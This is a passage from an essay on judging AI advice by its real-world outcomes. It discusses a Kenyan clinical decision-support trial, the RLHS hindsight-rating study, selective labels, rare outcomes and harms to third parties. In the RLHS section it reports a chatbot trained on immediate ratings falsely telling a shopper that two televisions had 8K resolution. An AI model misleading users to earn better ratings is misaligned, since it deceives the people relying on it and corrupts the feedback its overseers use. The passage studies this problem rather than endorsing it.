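None of these differences was statistically significant. In the later trial, treatment failure looks slightly more common with the tool, but the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. After allowing for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. This is consistent with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients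 to one more.

Expert scores alone would again have suggested a clear improvement. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool, and the figure for the diagnosis was similar. The headline of the University of Birmingham's announcement refers to these better decisions, not to patients' outcomes. Patients, who never saw the tool, gave a median satisfaction score of 4 in both groups, which alone would have suggested no effect.

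Better decisions may have helped patients too little for this trial to detect, especially as only about 2% had a treatment failure. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. In the first study, officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and the reviewing physicians saw only the notes. Language models judging the same notes favoured the tool more than the physicians did. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because officers adapted to what such models look for, since AI Consult also uses a language model to assess notes.

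Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her find a possible heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, so that one referral was checked against its outcome. But she couldn't observe what would have happened without AI Consult, so her belief that she would have missed the defect is an estimate, like the developers' 20%.

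### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

A user who rates an answer immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the answer influences that prediction. Ordinary ratings sometimes reflect later regret, as they did in Anthropic's thumbs data, but only if users return to the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose training models on ratings that evaluators give after seeing the consequences. They simulate these consequences with a language model because real ones would take time and could hurt people.

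In the main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the shopper can't. The shopper asks questions, then buys one or none. In ordinary training, the shopper then rates the chatbot immediately. With simulated hindsight, the shopper learns whether the purchase has the feature before giving a rating. A language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings for training.

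Liang and colleagues also scored each decision directly. A purchase without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. They then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in one of the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
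|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item | 64% | 23% |

Judged by immediate ratings, the two chatbots would have seemed equally good. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a model trained on immediate ratings told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

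Simulated consequences could bring the simulator's own errors into training. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm than errors in people's predictions, because the simulator doesn't have to be given what the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot then can't earn a higher rating by misleading it. They also tried the chatbot's own model as the simulator, which was smaller and less accurate. With one training method, this gave an average score of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

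That is encouraging for shopping, where success depends on a listed feature, but deposits are harder. If the simulator makes the same mistake as the chatbot and gives landlords 60 days, it may describe a landlord who returns the money on day 59 and has no trouble. The evaluator will then reward the wrong answer, even if the chatbot did nothing to mislead the simulator. A shared mistake is most likely when the chatbot and the simulator are the same model or were trained on similar text. A simulator that looked up the law would be safer.

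Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings become more accurate as evaluators see further ahead. Suppose rewards shrink in importance by a factor γ with each step into the future, and every reward lies between *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ. If evaluators see *N* steps of consequences, the steps they don't see can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(*N* + 1) × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ)

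With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 with no hindsight, about 2.2 with 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.1 with 50. The proof covers consequences that come too late for evaluators to see, but not consequences that the simulator gets wrong.

In the experiment with real people, ratings given in hindsight could also miss some bad advice. Shoppers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so if the chatbot had talked one of them out of a suitable television, her later rating couldn't have reflected it.

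### Outcomes that depend on following the advice

The shoppers who bought nothing are an example of the selective labels problem, in which somebody's decision determines whether an outcome becomes known. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A court can find out whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed one would have. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where only some patients receive the test that settles whether they have a disease. Estimates of how well doctors or algorithms diagnose the disease can be wrong if they are based only on the tested patients.

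The outcome of an AI answer often depends on whether the user follows it. Suppose that users in the worked example follow half of the answers they believe are good and none that they know are faulty, and that the developer always learns whether a followed answer was right.

| Kind of answer | All answers | Answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Visible error | 10,000 | 0 |
| Plausible error | 10,000 | 5,000 |

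The developer sees 45,000 outcomes, and 89% of them show that the answer was right, although only 80% of all answers are good. Checking outcomes reveals plausible errors, which thumbs ratings miss, but not visible errors, because nobody acts on an answer they can see is wrong.

The estimate gets worse if some users know enough to ignore plausible errors. A landlord who remembers the deadline from his last tenancy won't wait 60 days. If users follow only a fifth of the plausible errors, 40,000 of the 42,000 outcomes (95%) are good.

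Reweighting can't fully correct this. Inverse-probability weighting would divide by the chance that users follow an answer, and for visible errors that chance is zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual corrections require every case to have some chance of selection, which is rarely realistic with selective labels. Another obstacle is that the landlord's memory of his last tenancy isn't in the conversation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decisions based on such unrecorded information and obtains only partial results without further assumptions. In the table above, the developer knows that 40,000 answers were right and 5,000 were wrong, but has no outcomes for the other 55,000, so the share of good answers could be anywhere from 40% to 95%.

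Random assignment lets researchers compare everyone who had access to the AI with everyone who didn't, whether or not they followed its advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them. Agweyu and colleagues analysed patients according to which group their officer was in. Looking only at patients whose officers followed the alerts might have picked out the more careful officers or the simpler cases. Their result estimates what happens when clinics introduce the tool, but it may understate how much the advice would help if officers always followed it.

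### Rare outcomes, other causes and delay

Outcome checks can require far more cases than an expert audit. Suppose a chatbot's advice delays the return of a tenant's deposit in 1% of conversations, and the developer wants to know whether a new version halves that rate. If nothing else delayed deposits, following about 4,700 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. But if 10% of tenants get their deposits late for other reasons, the developer has to distinguish 11% from 10.5%, which takes about 60,000 conversations with each version.

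The Kenyan trial was too small to detect modest differences in the rarest outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and say they would have needed more than 100,000 patients. They also acknowledge that 14 days may have been too short to see every effect. A longer study would catch harms that take longer to appear, but the developer might have replaced the model before the results arrived. Even with two weeks of follow-up, their results came out about a year after the last patient enrolled.

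Losing touch with a few patients can matter when an outcome is rare. Agweyu and colleagues lost track of 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other, together less than 1% of all patients, but each group had only about 100 treatment failures. If treatment had failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the failure rates would have been 3.4% with the tool and 2.0% without. In the opposite case, they would have been 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is likely. In the first study, more than 60% of patients didn't answer the eight-day call, and Korom and colleagues treat those results as exploratory.

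### Outcomes that are hard to value

Developers can also misread outcomes they record accurately. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they felt they needed, whether or not they did. A clinic that counted every outside visit as a failure would therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

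Time is an incomplete measure of programmers' work for a similar reason. Some developers in METR's later experiment said that the quality of their code or how much documentation they wrote depended on whether they could use AI. People may not even agree on which outcome is better when the advice is personal. If a woman stops speaking to her sister after consulting a chatbot, the advice may have damaged a good relationship or helped her leave a bad one.

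### Recording what happens to other people

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only for the outcomes researchers record. Suppose a developer randomly gives 10,000 landlords the chatbot's answer about deposits and another 10,000 a link to the law. The first group returns 1,100 deposits late and the second returns 1,000. The chatbot's answer has therefore added about 100 delays, although nobody can tell which of the 1,100 it caused.

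If the developer records only what happens to the landlords, it won't see this harm. It may even conclude that the chatbot's answer is better than the link, because landlords who keep the money longer have more cash and may be more satisfied.

Like the tenant, the Kenyan patients were affected by an AI system that somebody else used. Agweyu and colleagues could measure the effect because they got the patients' consent before the visit and followed up with nearly all of them, including those who hadn't complained. A chatbot developer usually doesn't know who the tenants are. But if landlords had to register deposits with a public body, that body could compare when the two groups of landlords returned them, without giving the developer any tenant's name. No register would show that a chatbot's message had damaged a friendship, so researchers would have to ask the friend.
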